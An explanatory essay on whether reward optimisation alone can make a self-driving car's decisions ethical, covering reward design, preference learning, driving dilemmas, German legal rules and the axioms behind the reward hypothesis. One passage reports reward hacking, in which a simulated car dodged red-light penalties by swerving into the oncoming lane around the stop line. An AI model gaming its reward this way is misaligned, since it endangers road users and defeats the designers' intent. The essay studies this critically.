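# Can reward optimisation alone make a self-driving car's decisions ethical, and what evidence would show it?

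## How a car is trained by reward, and what an ethical decision would be

A self-driving car converts sensor data into steering, braking and acceleration many times a second. One way to produce the software is reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program tries actions, receives a score after each one, and gradually shifts towards the behaviour that earns the highest total. The engineers decide what raises or lowers the score.

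Many of the resulting choices, such as how much room to leave a cyclist or how fast to pass a row of parked cars, affect other people's safety. In rare emergencies, called driving dilemmas, every available action puts someone at serious risk. The question is whether reward alone can make a car's choices ethical, both in dilemmas and in ordinary traffic.

The debate about driving dilemmas began with a thought experiment that the British philosopher Philippa Foot published in 1967. The driver of a runaway tram can only steer from one track to another, with five people on the first track and one on the second. Philosophers came to call this case and its variants the trolley problem. *The Ethical Decision Head* (Mbrice, Ali and colleagues, 2026) points out that Foot never meant it as a specification for engineers, but that it has become one for self-driving cars. The paper also cites a 2016 study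 by Jean-François Bonnefon and colleagues, in which people favoured saving the greater number in the abstract but resisted the principle when it applied to themselves or their families. The Moral Machine, an online survey of such choices, then showed how widely preferences vary between cultures.

Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, argue that the debate's focus on rare, extreme cases draws attention away from following distances, busy junctions and giving way to pedestrians, which together determine how safe the streets are. A single reward has to cover both emergencies and this routine driving.

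A self-driving car also differs from the tram because its makers settle its response in advance, for every vehicle that runs the same software, whereas Foot's driver decides on the spot. The deaths in Foot's case are certain, but a car's software can only work with probabilities.

### Learning from a score

The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, by Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), sets out the parts of a reinforcement learning problem. The state describes where the car is, how fast it is going and where the other road users are at one moment. The action is what the car does next. The policy, usually a trained neural network, gives an action for each state. After each action, the environment moves to a new state, partly by chance, and the reward function returns a single number for that step.

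Training repeats this cycle a great many times, and the program uses the record to adjust the policy. Nobody tells the program which action was correct, so it has to try actions whose results it cannot yet predict, while still using those that have earned reward. It often also has to work out which of many earlier actions led to a delayed reward. For instance, braking for a pedestrian reduces the car's progress now but avoids a large penalty two seconds later.

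What training maximises is the expected return:

J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + … ]

Here π is the policy, r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ the reward at the next, and so on. The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. E stands for the expected value, the average over everything that might happen, weighted by probability. The whole expression is the average discounted total reward from driving by policy π, and the best policy is the one with the highest average.

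E and γ both affect how much danger counts in training. Because of E, a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 1,000 points weighs as much as the certain loss of one point. If γ is 0.99 and the car acts ten times a second, a penalty ten seconds away counts for about 37% of the same penalty now.

In the textbook's formulation, the reward depends only on the current state and action, and researchers call this a Markov reward. What happened earlier, such as whether the pedestrian or the car ignored a red light, therefore affects the reward only if the designers included it in the description of the state.

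Trial and error on public roads would injure people, so most of this training takes place in a simulator. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) built one such system on a digital map of the Estonian city of Tartu and describe it in detail in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*. Each run places 32 vehicles, from bicycles to buses, in a 200-metre square and lasts up to 40 seconds. The same policy drives all the moving vehicles, which is what "self-play" means. Every tenth of a second, the policy receives the positions and speeds of up to 63 nearby objects and sets the steering and acceleration. The input doesn't label objects as pedestrians or vehicles, although their size and speed strongly suggest which they are.

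One of their two networks trained on 57 years' worth of driving and the other on 630 years' worth, in eight to ten days on a single graphics processor. Gigaflow, a larger system whose method Sisask and colleagues followed, covered 1.6 billion simulated kilometres in ten days, according to *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026).

A search on this scale finds whatever scores well under the reward as written, including behaviour nobody intended, which engineers call reward hacking. The Tartu system penalised a car for running a red light when it crossed the stop line, which spanned only the lane entering the junction. Sisask and colleagues inspected 110 red-light violations in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, and found that in about 16% of them the car had avoided the penalty by moving into the oncoming lane and going round the line.

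Besides using reinforcement learning, developers can train a driving policy from recordings of human driving. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues, 2026) describes imitation learning, in which the program copies the recorded driving, and inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from it. Developers also combine these methods. The robotaxi company Waymo, for example, has combined imitation with reinforcement learning on more than 100,000 miles of real driving data.

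### A reward written by hand

Someone has to supply the reward function, usually by listing the things that matter, measuring each one, multiplying it by a weight and adding up the results. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) finds that current systems typically use such a weighted sum. Common terms include progress, collisions, comfort and traffic rules.

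The Tartu system, for example, gives the car 0.25 points for reaching a waypoint on the planned route. At the highest weights, which Sisask and colleagues also use for testing, the car loses 1 point for crossing a red light. For a collision with another vehicle, the system deducts 1 point plus a tenth of a point for every metre per second of speed. A collision at 36 km/h (10 metres per second) therefore deducts 2 points, the same number the car gains from eight waypoints. It also ends the run, so the car misses any points it would have gained afterwards.

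Li and Okhrin use a different scale: 25 points for arriving, minus 10 for hitting a vehicle, minus 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist, and minus 15 for leaving the road. On those figures alone, driving off an empty road is as bad as hitting a pedestrian. (Li and Okhrin do not rely on those figures alone, since they measure danger to people separately.)

Every such list fixes how much unlike things count against one another, whether or not its designers thought of these weights as moral judgements. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025) explicitly aims to combine the conflicting objectives of driving into one numerical value. Adding more ingredients does not change this, because a function of many attributes still produces a single measure to optimise, as *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) notes.

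### An example with three actions

A hypothetical case shows the rates at which the reward trades one harm against another. Two pedestrians have stepped in front of a car carrying one passenger, and the car cannot stop in time. It can stay in its lane, swerve left towards a cyclist, or swerve right into a barrier.

| Action | Who is at risk | Risk of death for each | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
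| Stay in lane | Two pedestrians | 40% | 0.8 |
| Swerve left | One cyclist | 50% | 0.5 |
| Swerve right | One passenger | 30% | 0.3 |

Suppose the reward is −1 for each death and 0 for everything else. The expected returns are then −0.8, −0.5 and −0.3, and the policy with the highest expected return steers into the barrier.

Now suppose the designers give the passenger's death a weight of w and leave the other weights at 1. Hitting the barrier then has an expected penalty of 0.3w, and it remains the best action until that penalty reaches 0.5, at w = 5/3 (about 1.67). Above that weight, the car swerves into the cyclist. It never stays in its lane, because the penalty for hitting the cyclist (0.5) is always lower than the penalty for hitting the pedestrians (0.8). Raising w from 1.6 to 1.7 would look trivial in a configuration file, but it moves the danger from the passenger to the cyclist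 and raises the expected number of deaths from 0.3 to 0.5.

The example leaves out injuries, legal fault and doubt about the percentages, which a real car has to estimate. Li and Okhrin calculate risk as the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do. They derive the harm from the two parties' speeds and masses and the angle of impact.

### A reward learned from comparisons

*Gen-Drive* (2024) collects comparisons because even human evaluators find it hard to score a traffic scene accurately. Many people could watch two clips and say which car behaved better, though few could say whether a passenger's death should be given a weight of 1.6 or 1.7.

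Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used video games and simulated robots to show that modern neural networks can learn from a reward estimated from people's preferences. While the policy acts, people compare pairs of one- to two-second clips of its behaviour and say which they prefer, and a second network adjusts its reward estimates to fit their answers. The policy then trains on those estimates. A few hours of human time were enough for most of the tasks.

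The link between answers and scores is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / ( e^r(A) + e^r(B) )

Here r(A) and r(B) are the total rewards of the two clips, and e is a constant, about 2.718. If the totals are equal, the probability is one half. The probability depends only on the difference between the totals, as with chess ratings, so the zero point of the scale is arbitrary.

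In an invented survey about the same three actions, 75 of 100 people prefer hitting the barrier to hitting the cyclist. The odds are 3 to 1, so hitting the barrier must score higher by the natural logarithm of 3, which is 1.10. Another 100 people compare hitting the cyclist with staying in lane, and 60 prefer hitting the cyclist. The odds are 1.5 to 1, so hitting the cyclist must score 0.41 higher. If staying in lane scores 0, hitting the cyclist scores 0.41 and hitting the barrier scores about 1.50.

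These scores also predict the result of a comparison nobody has been asked to make yet. The odds of preferring the barrier to staying in lane should be 3 × 1.5 = 4.5 to 1, which means about 82 people in 100 would choose the barrier. If a third group splits 55 to 45 instead, no set of three scores can reproduce all three results. The model assumes that all the answers reflect a single scale, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the method, describes the model as a useful approximation of human preferences.

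The scores measure how far people agree, not how much harm an action does. A gap of 1.10 means a three-to-one split, however strongly each side feels. A policy that maximises this reward chooses the barrier every time, although a quarter of the people asked would have chosen otherwise. Christiano and colleagues also let people mark two clips as impossible to compare, and left those pairs out of the data used to fit the reward. That does little harm when the clips show a simulated robot, but when the choice is between protecting a cyclist and protecting a passenger, "I cannot compare these" may be a considered moral answer.

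Researchers have already used learned rewards for driving. *Learning Personalized Driving Styles via Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes earlier work that trained lane changes on pairs of short driving segments. Mbrice and colleagues apply the method to emergencies in which braking will not prevent a collision, with the same three actions as in the example. Their total reward combines a learned part, weighted 0.7 by default, with a hand-written safety part, weighted 0.3.

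### What "alone" rules out

Reward optimisation alone means that maximising one reward entirely determines how the car behaves. People still choose the weights or compare the clips beforehand. The definition excludes separate constraints, rules that override the policy, and human decisions while the car is driving, such as a remote operator taking control.

Constrained reinforcement learning maximises a reward while keeping a separately measured cost below a set limit. Li and Okhrin apply the limit to the expected total cost over a whole drive, so it constrains the car's overall behaviour but does not by itself determine what the car does in any one emergency.

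Multi-objective reinforcement learning keeps separate scores, such as one for the people in the car and one for those outside it, and combines or ranks them by a stated rule. Under one such rule, lexical priority, no gain in a lower-ranked score can outweigh any loss in a higher-ranked one.

A rule layer restricts the list of actions. In the example, a rule against steering the car into a person who was not in danger would remove the swerve towards the cyclist, leaving the barrier at 0.3w and staying in lane at 0.8. Staying in lane now wins, but only when the passenger weight w exceeds 8/3, or about 2.67. With a weight of 2, the reward alone sends the car into the cyclist, and adding the rule sends it into the barrier instead.

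The rule permits the car to steer into the barrier because the barrier is not a person, even though this endangers a passenger who was also safe. A broader rule against endangering anyone who was safe would forbid that too, leaving only the lane with the two pedestrians.

Designers can also write a rule into the reward as a very large penalty. Mbrice and colleagues include an optional penalty of 100 points if the car swerves and injures a pedestrian. This still counts as reward optimisation alone, because the penalty is one more term in the sum. In a single situation like the example, a large enough penalty leads to the same action as an outright ban.

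### Ethical by which standard

Judging which action is right requires a standard from outside the reward, because the arithmetic doesn't show this. The standard can be a moral theory, people's considered judgements, or the law and official rules. A car is ethically aligned if its conduct agrees with the stated standard.

In the example, the right action depends on the ethical standard used. A utilitarian who counts every death equally would steer into the barrier. Mbrice and colleagues also test what they call a Kantian standard, under which the car must always keep its course, though many Kantians would dispute this reading. By that standard the car should stay in lane, where the expected number of deaths is highest. Someone who thinks a car owes its passengers special protection may accept swerving towards the cyclist. Considered judgements are no easier to apply if people give one answer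 about cars in general and another about the car their family is in.

A claim that a trained car behaves ethically can therefore be tested only once the person making it has named an ethical standard. Steering into the barrier meets the utilitarian standard but breaches the Kantian one, and driving data cannot show which standard is right.

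## What would count as evidence for and against

A car trained by reward can fall short of an ethical standard in several ways. Perhaps no reward describes the right conduct, or one does but nobody has managed to write it down. Or the reward is correct, and training has not found the behaviour that scores highest. Evidence of one fault may reveal nothing about the others, so it helps to divide the question into three claims, each about a named standard and a stated range of situations:

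- Representation: some reward function exists whose best policy always does what the standard requires.
- Specification: people can find that function, either by writing it or by fitting it to comparisons.
- Optimisation: training on it produces a policy that does what the standard requires, including in situations that did not occur in training.

Anyone who relies on reward optimisation alone needs all three claims to be true.

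### Proofs, counterexamples and simulations

Whether a reward function can represent the ethical standard is a question for mathematics and philosophy. Someone could support the claim that it can by producing a reward function and showing that every policy that maximises it meets the standard, or refute the claim by showing that no permitted reward function has this property.

One sound counterexample would refute the universal claim that a suitable reward exists for every reasonable ethical standard. Suppose a standard requires a car to take more of the danger on itself if it ran a red light, and less if the pedestrian did. If the state includes only positions and speeds, a Markov reward is the same in both cases, so the same actions are best in both, and the car may act wrongly in one of them. Successful drives in other situations, however many, would not refute the counterexample.

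The counterexample is sound only if the standard requires different treatment and the proof covers every reward the claim allows. A defender can add the traffic light's history to the state, which may well answer the counterexample but replaces the original claim with a narrower one.

A failed search is much weaker evidence, because even if engineers try 500 sets of weights and none produces the right conduct, another set might.

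For the same reason, simulations mainly provide evidence about specification and optimisation. A simulation tests particular rewards and training runs. If the car does well, at least one reward was good enough for the scenarios tested, but if it does badly, another reward or longer training with the same one might still have worked.

Researchers can often tell a specification failure from an optimisation failure by checking whether the right action would have scored higher. In the earlier example with the two pedestrians, the cyclist and the barrier, suppose the standard is to minimise expected deaths. The car should steer into the barrier (0.3 expected deaths), but it swerves into the cyclist (0.5). If the designers gave the passenger's death a weight of 2, the barrier scores −0.6 and the cyclist −0.5. The car took the higher-scoring action, so the designers specified the wrong reward. If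 the weight was 1, the barrier scores −0.3 and the cyclist still scores −0.5, so training failed to find the better action. On a longer drive, researchers would have to replay the moment many times with each action and average the total reward that follows.

Good conduct can also come from a wrong reward. Any passenger weight below about 1.67 sends the car into the barrier, so we can't tell from this case whether the weight is 1 or 1.6. If the passenger's risk of death rises to 40%, the barrier's penalty is 0.4 with a weight of 1 and 0.64 with a weight of 1.6, against 0.5 for the cyclist, so the two weights lead to different actions. Support for the specification claim has to come from cases in which plausible rewards lead to different actions, and from cases that the designers did not use to set the weights. Repeated failure by careful teams with good data and plenty of time would count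 against the claim, though never as conclusively as a proof.

### Why the reward must not contain the answer

Without a limit on what the reward may depend on, the representation claim is trivial. Take any standard that identifies at least one available action as right in each situation, and define the reward R as follows:

R = 1 if the action is right by the standard, and 0 otherwise

A policy that always acts rightly earns a reward of 1 at every step. With a discount factor of γ, its total over an unlimited drive is 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 if γ is 0.99. Any wrong action lowers the total, so every policy that earns the maximum follows the standard. The same construction works for a standard that requires cars to aim at cyclists.

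The construction leaves the hard part undone, because someone still has to work out which action is right in each situation. (Philosophers discuss a related move, called consequentialising, which recasts a moral view as the maximising of some value.)

An even simpler trick is to give a reward of 0 for everything. Every policy then earns the same total, so the right conduct is optimal, along with the worst. The representation claim must therefore be about every optimal policy, not just one.

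A fair test fixes in advance which facts the reward may use. These can reasonably include the facts that the standard treats as relevant, such as who is at risk, how severe the injuries would be, who caused the danger and who was already in it. The reward may not use the ethical verdict or any term that presupposes it, such as "unjustified harm". It may penalise steering into someone who was safe a second earlier, which a simulator can measure, but not wronging someone. The same formula must also cover every situation, or designers could enter the right answers case by case.

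A test can also restrict the reward too tightly. A reward that depends only on speed and the number of collisions treats hitting a pedestrian the same as hitting a lamp post, so its failure is weak evidence about rewards in general.

Learned rewards are a borderline case. The network receives a description of what happened, which is allowed, but it is trained on people's verdicts. If it can only reproduce those verdicts, it is an answer key. Researchers can test the reward's specification by checking whether the network ranks new situations correctly.

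### The three standards

Each of the three standards gives researchers something different to test against. Researchers can use a moral theory to derive the required action even in cases nobody has been asked about, provided they agree on how to apply the theory. Testing against people's considered judgements requires answers that people gave after reflection, including some kept out of the training data. Laws and official rules are published, so anyone can check them, but they often leave gaps.

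Germany has gone further than most countries in writing such rules for driving dilemmas. Its transport minister appointed an ethics commission of fourteen philosophers, lawyers, theologians, engineers and consumer advocates, chaired by Udo Di Fabio, a former Federal Constitutional Court judge. Its report, *Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), contains twenty rules.

Rule 5 requires manufacturers to design the technology so that dilemmas do not arise, for example by making cars drive defensively. Rule 7 puts protecting human life before protecting animals or property. Rule 8 covers decisions between one human life and another, which the Commission holds depend on the actual situation and nobody can program in a way that is "ethically unquestionable". A driver who kills one person to save several acts unlawfully under German law but is not necessarily culpable. A court decides culpability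 afterwards from the circumstances, whereas a programmer would have to decide what the car does beforehand and in general terms.

This objection applies to any method of settling such decisions in advance, including rules, so adding a rule layer to a reward-trained car does not answer it.

When an accident is unavoidable, Rule 9 strictly prohibits any distinction based on personal features, such as age, gender, or physical or mental constitution. It also prohibits offsetting victims against one another, although general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable". Under the same rule, people who help create traffic risks must not sacrifice those who do not.

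The rule seems to both forbid and permit counting victims because the Ethics Commission treats identified people differently from victims who are not yet known. Sacrificing one identified person to save several is wrong in its view. But when engineers write the software, nobody knows who the victims will be, so minimising their number can be in everyone's interest, as with compulsory vaccination, if it reduces the risk to every road user equally. The members could not agree on cases where several people are already in immediate danger and the only question is how many to save, and they recommended further study.

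To test the equal-risk condition, researchers have to measure the risk to each group of road users, because total deaths can hide an increase for one group. Suppose new software cuts annual road deaths in a city from 12 to 8. Pedestrian deaths fall from 6 to 2 and passenger deaths from 4 to 2, but cyclist deaths rise from 2 to 4. The new software scores better under a reward that counts every death equally, but it fails the Commission's condition because the danger to cyclists has doubled.

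In the example with three actions, the rules most clearly exclude swerving into the cyclist, who would die to save others. They do not clearly settle the choice between hitting the barrier and hitting the pedestrians. The Commission says a car's user has no duty to sacrifice their own life, but it also forbids sacrificing people who are not involved in creating the risk. People could disagree about whether that protects two pedestrians who have stepped into the road.

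The German government adopted an action plan to implement the rules on 23 August 2017, according to Bird & Bird's *German Government to adopt ethical rules for automated driving*. Legislation followed in 2021. The government's bill, the *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes*, was meant to move driverless vehicles from trials into regular operation, at first in defined areas.

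Section 1e of the Road Traffic Act, as parliament enacted it in 2021, requires such a vehicle to obey traffic law without a driver's help and to have an accident-avoidance system. The system must meet three conditions:

- its design must aim to avoid and reduce harm;
- if the vehicle cannot avoid harming one legally protected interest or another, the system must take account of their importance, with human life as the highest priority; and
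- if the vehicle cannot avoid endangering human lives, the system must not weight them further according to personal characteristics.

Section 1e does not include the Commission's ban on offsetting victims or its protection for people who are not involved, so a car could comply with the section and still breach the Commission's rule 9.

The three standards can also conflict. In *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, an interview with the Technical University of Munich, Commission member Christoph Lütge said that a car that must hit either a child or an older person should not decide on the basis of age, physical condition or sex. Suppose that, at the same speed, the collision would have a 30% chance of killing the older person and a 10% chance of killing the child. A utilitarian who minimises expected deaths would steer towards the child. If most people in a survey wanted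 to spare the child, a car trained on a reward fitted to their answers would steer towards the older person. Section 1e rules out both policies if age determines the choice.

Even without a term for age, a reward could lead the car to treat people differently by age if it used an accurate estimate of each person's risk of death, because older people are more fragile. Researchers have to name the ethical standard they are testing before they see the results, because almost any behaviour will satisfy some standard.

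### A fair test of "alone"

To find out whether a car needs anything besides its reward, researchers have to compare a car trained on a reward alone with one trained on the same reward plus something else, such as a rule against steering into people who were not in danger. If the car with the rule injures fewer people, the rule may be the reason, but so may any other difference between the cars.

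Both cars need the same information. If the rule layer uses exact positions from the simulator while the policy works from noisy sensor estimates, better information could explain the whole result. The designers of the reward-only car should also be free to express the rule as a penalty in the reward.

Researchers should give each method the same number of tuning attempts, the same training data and the same amount of simulated driving. A team that tries fifty limits for its constraint but only one set of reward weights will probably conclude that constraints work better. Because chance affects training, researchers should also repeat it from several random starting points.

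Finally, they should score both cars in new scenarios, using a measure that neither car was trained on. If the measure is the same quantity that the constraint limits, the constrained car has an advantage. A separate crash model could estimate injuries, or people who took no part in fitting the reward could judge the driving. The reward-only car must drive without any automatic braking system or remote operator, since otherwise it is not driving on reward alone.

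If the car with the rule still does better, the rule helped, given that reward and that amount of training. A better reward might remove the difference, so the result is about how the reward was specified and optimised, and it leaves the representation claim open. If the two cars do equally well, the test detected no effect from the rule.

### How little a clean record proves

The number of scenarios determines how small a difference a test can detect. Suppose a car completes 75 scenarios, the size of one published simulation study of ordinary traffic, without a single failure. If its true failure rate is p and the scenarios are independent, the probability of 75 successes is (1 − p)⁷⁵. The highest failure rate compatible with this record at 95% confidence is the one that makes this probability 5%:

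(1 − p)⁷⁵ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/75) ≈ 0.039

A car that fails in about 4% of such situations would still get through 75 of them without a failure about one time in twenty. When a car has no failures, dividing 3 by the number of scenarios gives the approximate upper limit on its failure rate, at 95% confidence. Bringing that limit down to 1% takes about 300 scenarios without a failure, and 0.1% takes about 3,000.

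Comparisons have the same problem. Suppose both cars drive the same 75 scenarios, and the reward-only car fails in three while the car with the rule never fails. If the two cars were equally likely to fail, the reward-only car would still account for all three failures one time in eight (½ × ½ × ½).

The calculation also assumes that the scenarios are a random sample of the situations in question. Seventy-five versions of one junction provide less information than 75 different junctions, and if the car's designers choose the scenarios, they may leave out the ones it handles badly.

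### The moral Turing test

Some researchers have proposed comparing machines with people instead of with a written standard. In Alan Turing's test, a judge tries to tell a machine from a human by conversation alone. In 2000, the philosopher Colin Allen and colleagues discussed a moral version, which a machine passes if judges cannot distinguish its moral answers from a person's.

Aharoni and colleagues, in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), ran a moral Turing test on a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. People rated the model's moral evaluations more highly than those written by humans, but the model failed the test because people could tell which were which. The gap in ratings was larger for acts that directly harmed someone than for breaches of social convention.

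If a machine can fail a test while giving better answers than people do, the test measures how closely the machine resembles people. A car that always braked earlier than people do would fail because it would be easy to identify as a machine, while a car that sped and tailgated like an ordinary driver might pass.

Arnold and Scheutz (2016), in *Against the moral Turing test*, object to basing the test on imitation. They argue that a machine can pass it by deception or with inadequate reasoning, and may behave worse than it could. They propose verification instead, which would require engineers to build a system whose decisions explicitly represent norms, so that others can inspect its reasoning and use it to predict its behaviour.

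A neural network policy would have difficulty meeting this demand even if it always acted rightly. Its designers can publish the reward, but that does not show how the network chooses. Reward alone is therefore at a serious disadvantage if the standard includes verification. Even if the standard concerns only conduct, verification is still valuable because it would justify confidence about untested situations.

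*Black Box Deployed* (2025) takes the opposite approach for language models. It treats their inner workings as inaccessible, proposes ten criteria for judging how they function, and asks whether it is enough in practice for a model to behave well consistently and give intelligible reasons afterwards.

### Testing for moral competence

In a roadmap for testing language models, published in *Nature* in February 2026, Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and colleagues distinguish moral performance, which means producing acceptable answers, from moral competence, which means producing them because of the morally relevant considerations. A model may have seen the standard test questions, and discussion of them, during training, so Haas and colleagues call for unfamiliar cases in which researchers vary relevant and irrelevant details separately. Joshua May, a co-author, gave an example to the UAB Reporter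 (2026), his university's news site: a lie may be more acceptable if it protects a surprise party, but not because it is a Monday.

Few existing tests resemble driving. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts* (2026), surveyed 69 papers that evaluate the moral competence of language models. Fixed test cases were used in 66 of them and interactive ones in only two, and five included anything other than text. In almost all the papers, the case descriptions already picked out the morally relevant facts.

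Noticing the morally relevant facts is a separate skill from judging them. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) found that language models generally outperformed non-expert humans on standard written cases, but several did significantly worse than humans when the relevant facts were hidden among irrelevant details. Surveys about driving dilemmas don't test this skill either, since they tell respondents at once who is in danger. A car has to detect the child behind the parked van before any weight on the child's life can affect its steering.

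*Position* (2026) makes a related distinction between the values a system holds and its ability to work out what they require in practice. For a reward-trained car, this is roughly the difference between specification and optimisation.

The scoring method can also change the result. *MoReBench* (Handoko, Siegel and Lee, 2026) tests how language models reason about moral questions as well as what they conclude. Models' answers had scored poorly against its human-written marking guides for 1,000 cases. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) used the same cases but asked the models to write the marking guides themselves, and these agreed with the human guides better than the models' answers had. Researchers who test self-driving cars should choose the scoring method before the test, or they may choose the one that gives the result they hoped for.

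A driving policy produces steering and acceleration, not reasons, so researchers cannot test it by marking its explanations. They can still vary the situation and check whether its decisions are consistent. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) proposes measuring competence by structural conditions instead of a human baseline, before anyone decides which values a model should be aligned with. For a car, researchers could run the same scenario many times in a simulator, changing one detail at a time. The colour of a pedestrian's coat should not affect the car's decision, but whether a cyclist was already in danger should affect it if the chosen standard treats that as relevant.

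The same method can check for the distinctions that section 1e prohibits. The Tartu system receives each object's size but no label for age. Children are smaller than adults, so a policy with these inputs could treat the two differently without anyone intending it. Changing only a pedestrian's size and comparing the car's behaviour would help reveal this.

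## What mathematics shows about a single reward

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, proposed in 2004 that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected total of a single number received over time. Researchers call this the reward hypothesis. If it is true, some reward function expresses the goal of driving ethically.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) worked out exactly when the reward hypothesis holds in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*. They treat a goal as a ranking of histories, where a history is the full record of what the car observed and did. The outcome of a drive is uncertain, so the ranking also has to cover lotteries, which give each possible history a probability. Choosing a driving policy means choosing a lottery. They start with such a ranking and ask whether a reward can reproduce it.

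Bowling and colleagues prove that a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step, can reproduce a ranking if and only if the ranking satisfies five conditions, called axioms. Their theorem lets the discount factor vary from step to step, anywhere from 0 to 1. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern formulated four of the axioms in the 1940s, and Bowling and colleagues added one about time.

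### The five axioms

Completeness means that for any two lotteries, the ranking places one above the other or counts them as equally good. A designer who compares a faster journey with a slightly safer one is therefore not allowed to answer "I cannot compare these". Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, argue that an expert may rationally give that answer when speed conflicts with safety, and they use several rewards to represent it.

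Transitivity requires that if hitting a barrier ranks above hitting a cyclist, and hitting the cyclist ranks above hitting two pedestrians, then hitting the barrier ranks above hitting the pedestrians. Whether people's judgements are transitive is an empirical question.

Independence means that mixing the same alternative into two lotteries does not change their order. Suppose a careful policy ranks above a hasty one, and a coin toss each morning determines whether the car drives or stays in the garage. Driving carefully on the days it goes out must still rank above driving hastily on those days, because the garage days are the same either way.

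Continuity means that if one outcome is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, some gamble between the first and the third is exactly as good as the second. For example, arriving on time is better than arriving ten minutes late, which is better than killing a pedestrian. So there must be some probability of killing the pedestrian, perhaps one in many billions, at which taking that risk to arrive on time is exactly as good as arriving ten minutes late for certain.

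The axiom about time limits how an earlier event can affect the comparison of what follows. Let t be an event, such as waiting at a red light, and let A and B be two ways the journey could continue. If u is the total reward, the axiom amounts to this:

u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)]

The discount attached to the event, γ(t), lies between 0 and 1, so the wait at the red light can shrink or remove the difference between A and B but cannot reverse it.

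Without this fifth axiom, the other four still guarantee that a reward exists. Designers can define the reward for each event as how much it raises the value of the whole history so far. But calculating that may require a complete memory of the drive, so the reward is not necessarily Markov.

### Safety before everything else

Many people would say that no saving of time justifies any increase in the risk of killing someone. This rule, called lexical priority, ranks policies by their risk of death and uses delay only to break ties. It violates continuity because it ranks any gamble that includes a chance of death, however small, below arriving late.

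A single reward can still imitate lexical priority in some circumstances. Suppose the reward deducts one point for each second of delay and W points for a death. Of two policies, the safer one lowers the risk of death by at least d and adds at most D seconds of delay. It therefore gains at least W × d points and loses at most D, so it always scores higher if

W × d > D, which means W > D/d

If the delay never exceeds ten minutes (D = 600), and any two policies with different risks differ by at least one in a billion (d = 10⁻⁹), every weight above 6 × 10¹¹ reproduces the priority. At that weight, one death counts as much as about 19,000 years of delay.

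If d has no lower bound, no weight is large enough. With W at 6 × 10¹¹, the car would accept an extra risk of one in two billion to save ten minutes, because the reward deducts 300 points for the risk and 600 for the delay. With a higher weight, the same problem would occur at smaller risks. The risk a car imposes varies continuously with its speed and position, so d has no obvious lower bound in real driving.

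Very large weights also make training harder. At this weight, one death in a billion simulated trips changes the average score by as much as a ten-minute delay on every trip. The program would have to simulate many billions of trips to tell which of two careful policies was safer.

Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) use two numbers instead of one in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*. They start from a theorem that Melvin Hausner published in 1954. If a ranking of lotteries satisfies completeness, transitivity and independence, but not necessarily continuity, then each lottery can be assigned a list of numbers, and the lists are ordered like words in a dictionary. They add a "Safety First" axiom, which ranks any lottery with a chance of a critically unsafe outcome below every lottery without one. They prove that two numbers are then enough: the probability of staying safe and the expected reward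 if the car does stay safe.

In one example from Shakerinava and colleagues, a program moves around a small map on which some places carry a 10% risk of an unsafe outcome. It gives up a high reward at one junction because the other direction is safer, but goes towards the reward at another junction where both directions are equally safe. Shakerinava and colleagues also prove that every finite problem of this kind, with discounting, has a policy that is best from every starting point and never needs to act at random. The same is true of problems with ordinary rewards. Strict priority is therefore a coherent goal, although expressing it takes more than one reward.

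Strict priority for safety may not be a goal that anyone should want for a whole journey. Every trip carries some risk of killing someone, and a parked car carries almost none, so a car that followed strict priority might never set off. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that such "lexical" objectives suit only goals that cannot be traded off, which may be uncommon in practice. People who drive to work already trade a little safety for time, so the fact that a single reward cannot express strict priority is weak evidence against using one.

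Strict priority is more plausible within an emergency, as in the German Ethics Commission's rule that protecting human life comes before protecting property. In an emergency the car chooses among a few actions, and their risks to life usually differ by much more than one in a billion. If they differ by at least one in a thousand, and property damage never subtracts more than 100,000 points, any weight above 100 million on the risk to life is enough to keep life ahead of property.

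### A limit on risk

Engineers more often use constrained reinforcement learning to limit the expected total risk than give safety strict priority. Bowling and colleagues show that such an objective can violate independence. Their example is an abstract environment with two actions and four possible histories. The invented figures below have the same structure, with a limit of four serious injuries per million trips.

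| Driving style | Progress score | Serious injuries per million trips |
|---|---|---|
| Brisk | 10 | 6 |
| Steady | 8 | 4 |
| Cautious | 5 | 2 |

Steady driving ranks above brisk driving because brisk driving exceeds the limit. Now suppose the car drives cautiously on a random half of its trips. If it drives steadily on the rest, it averages three injuries and a progress score of 6.5; if it drives briskly, it averages four injuries and a score of 7.5. Both combinations are within the limit, so the one with brisk driving ranks higher. Mixing in the same cautious trips has reversed the order, which independence forbids.

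The limit also violates continuity. Steady driving is the best permitted policy and is exactly at the limit, so replacing even one steady trip in a million with a brisk one makes the policy forbidden.

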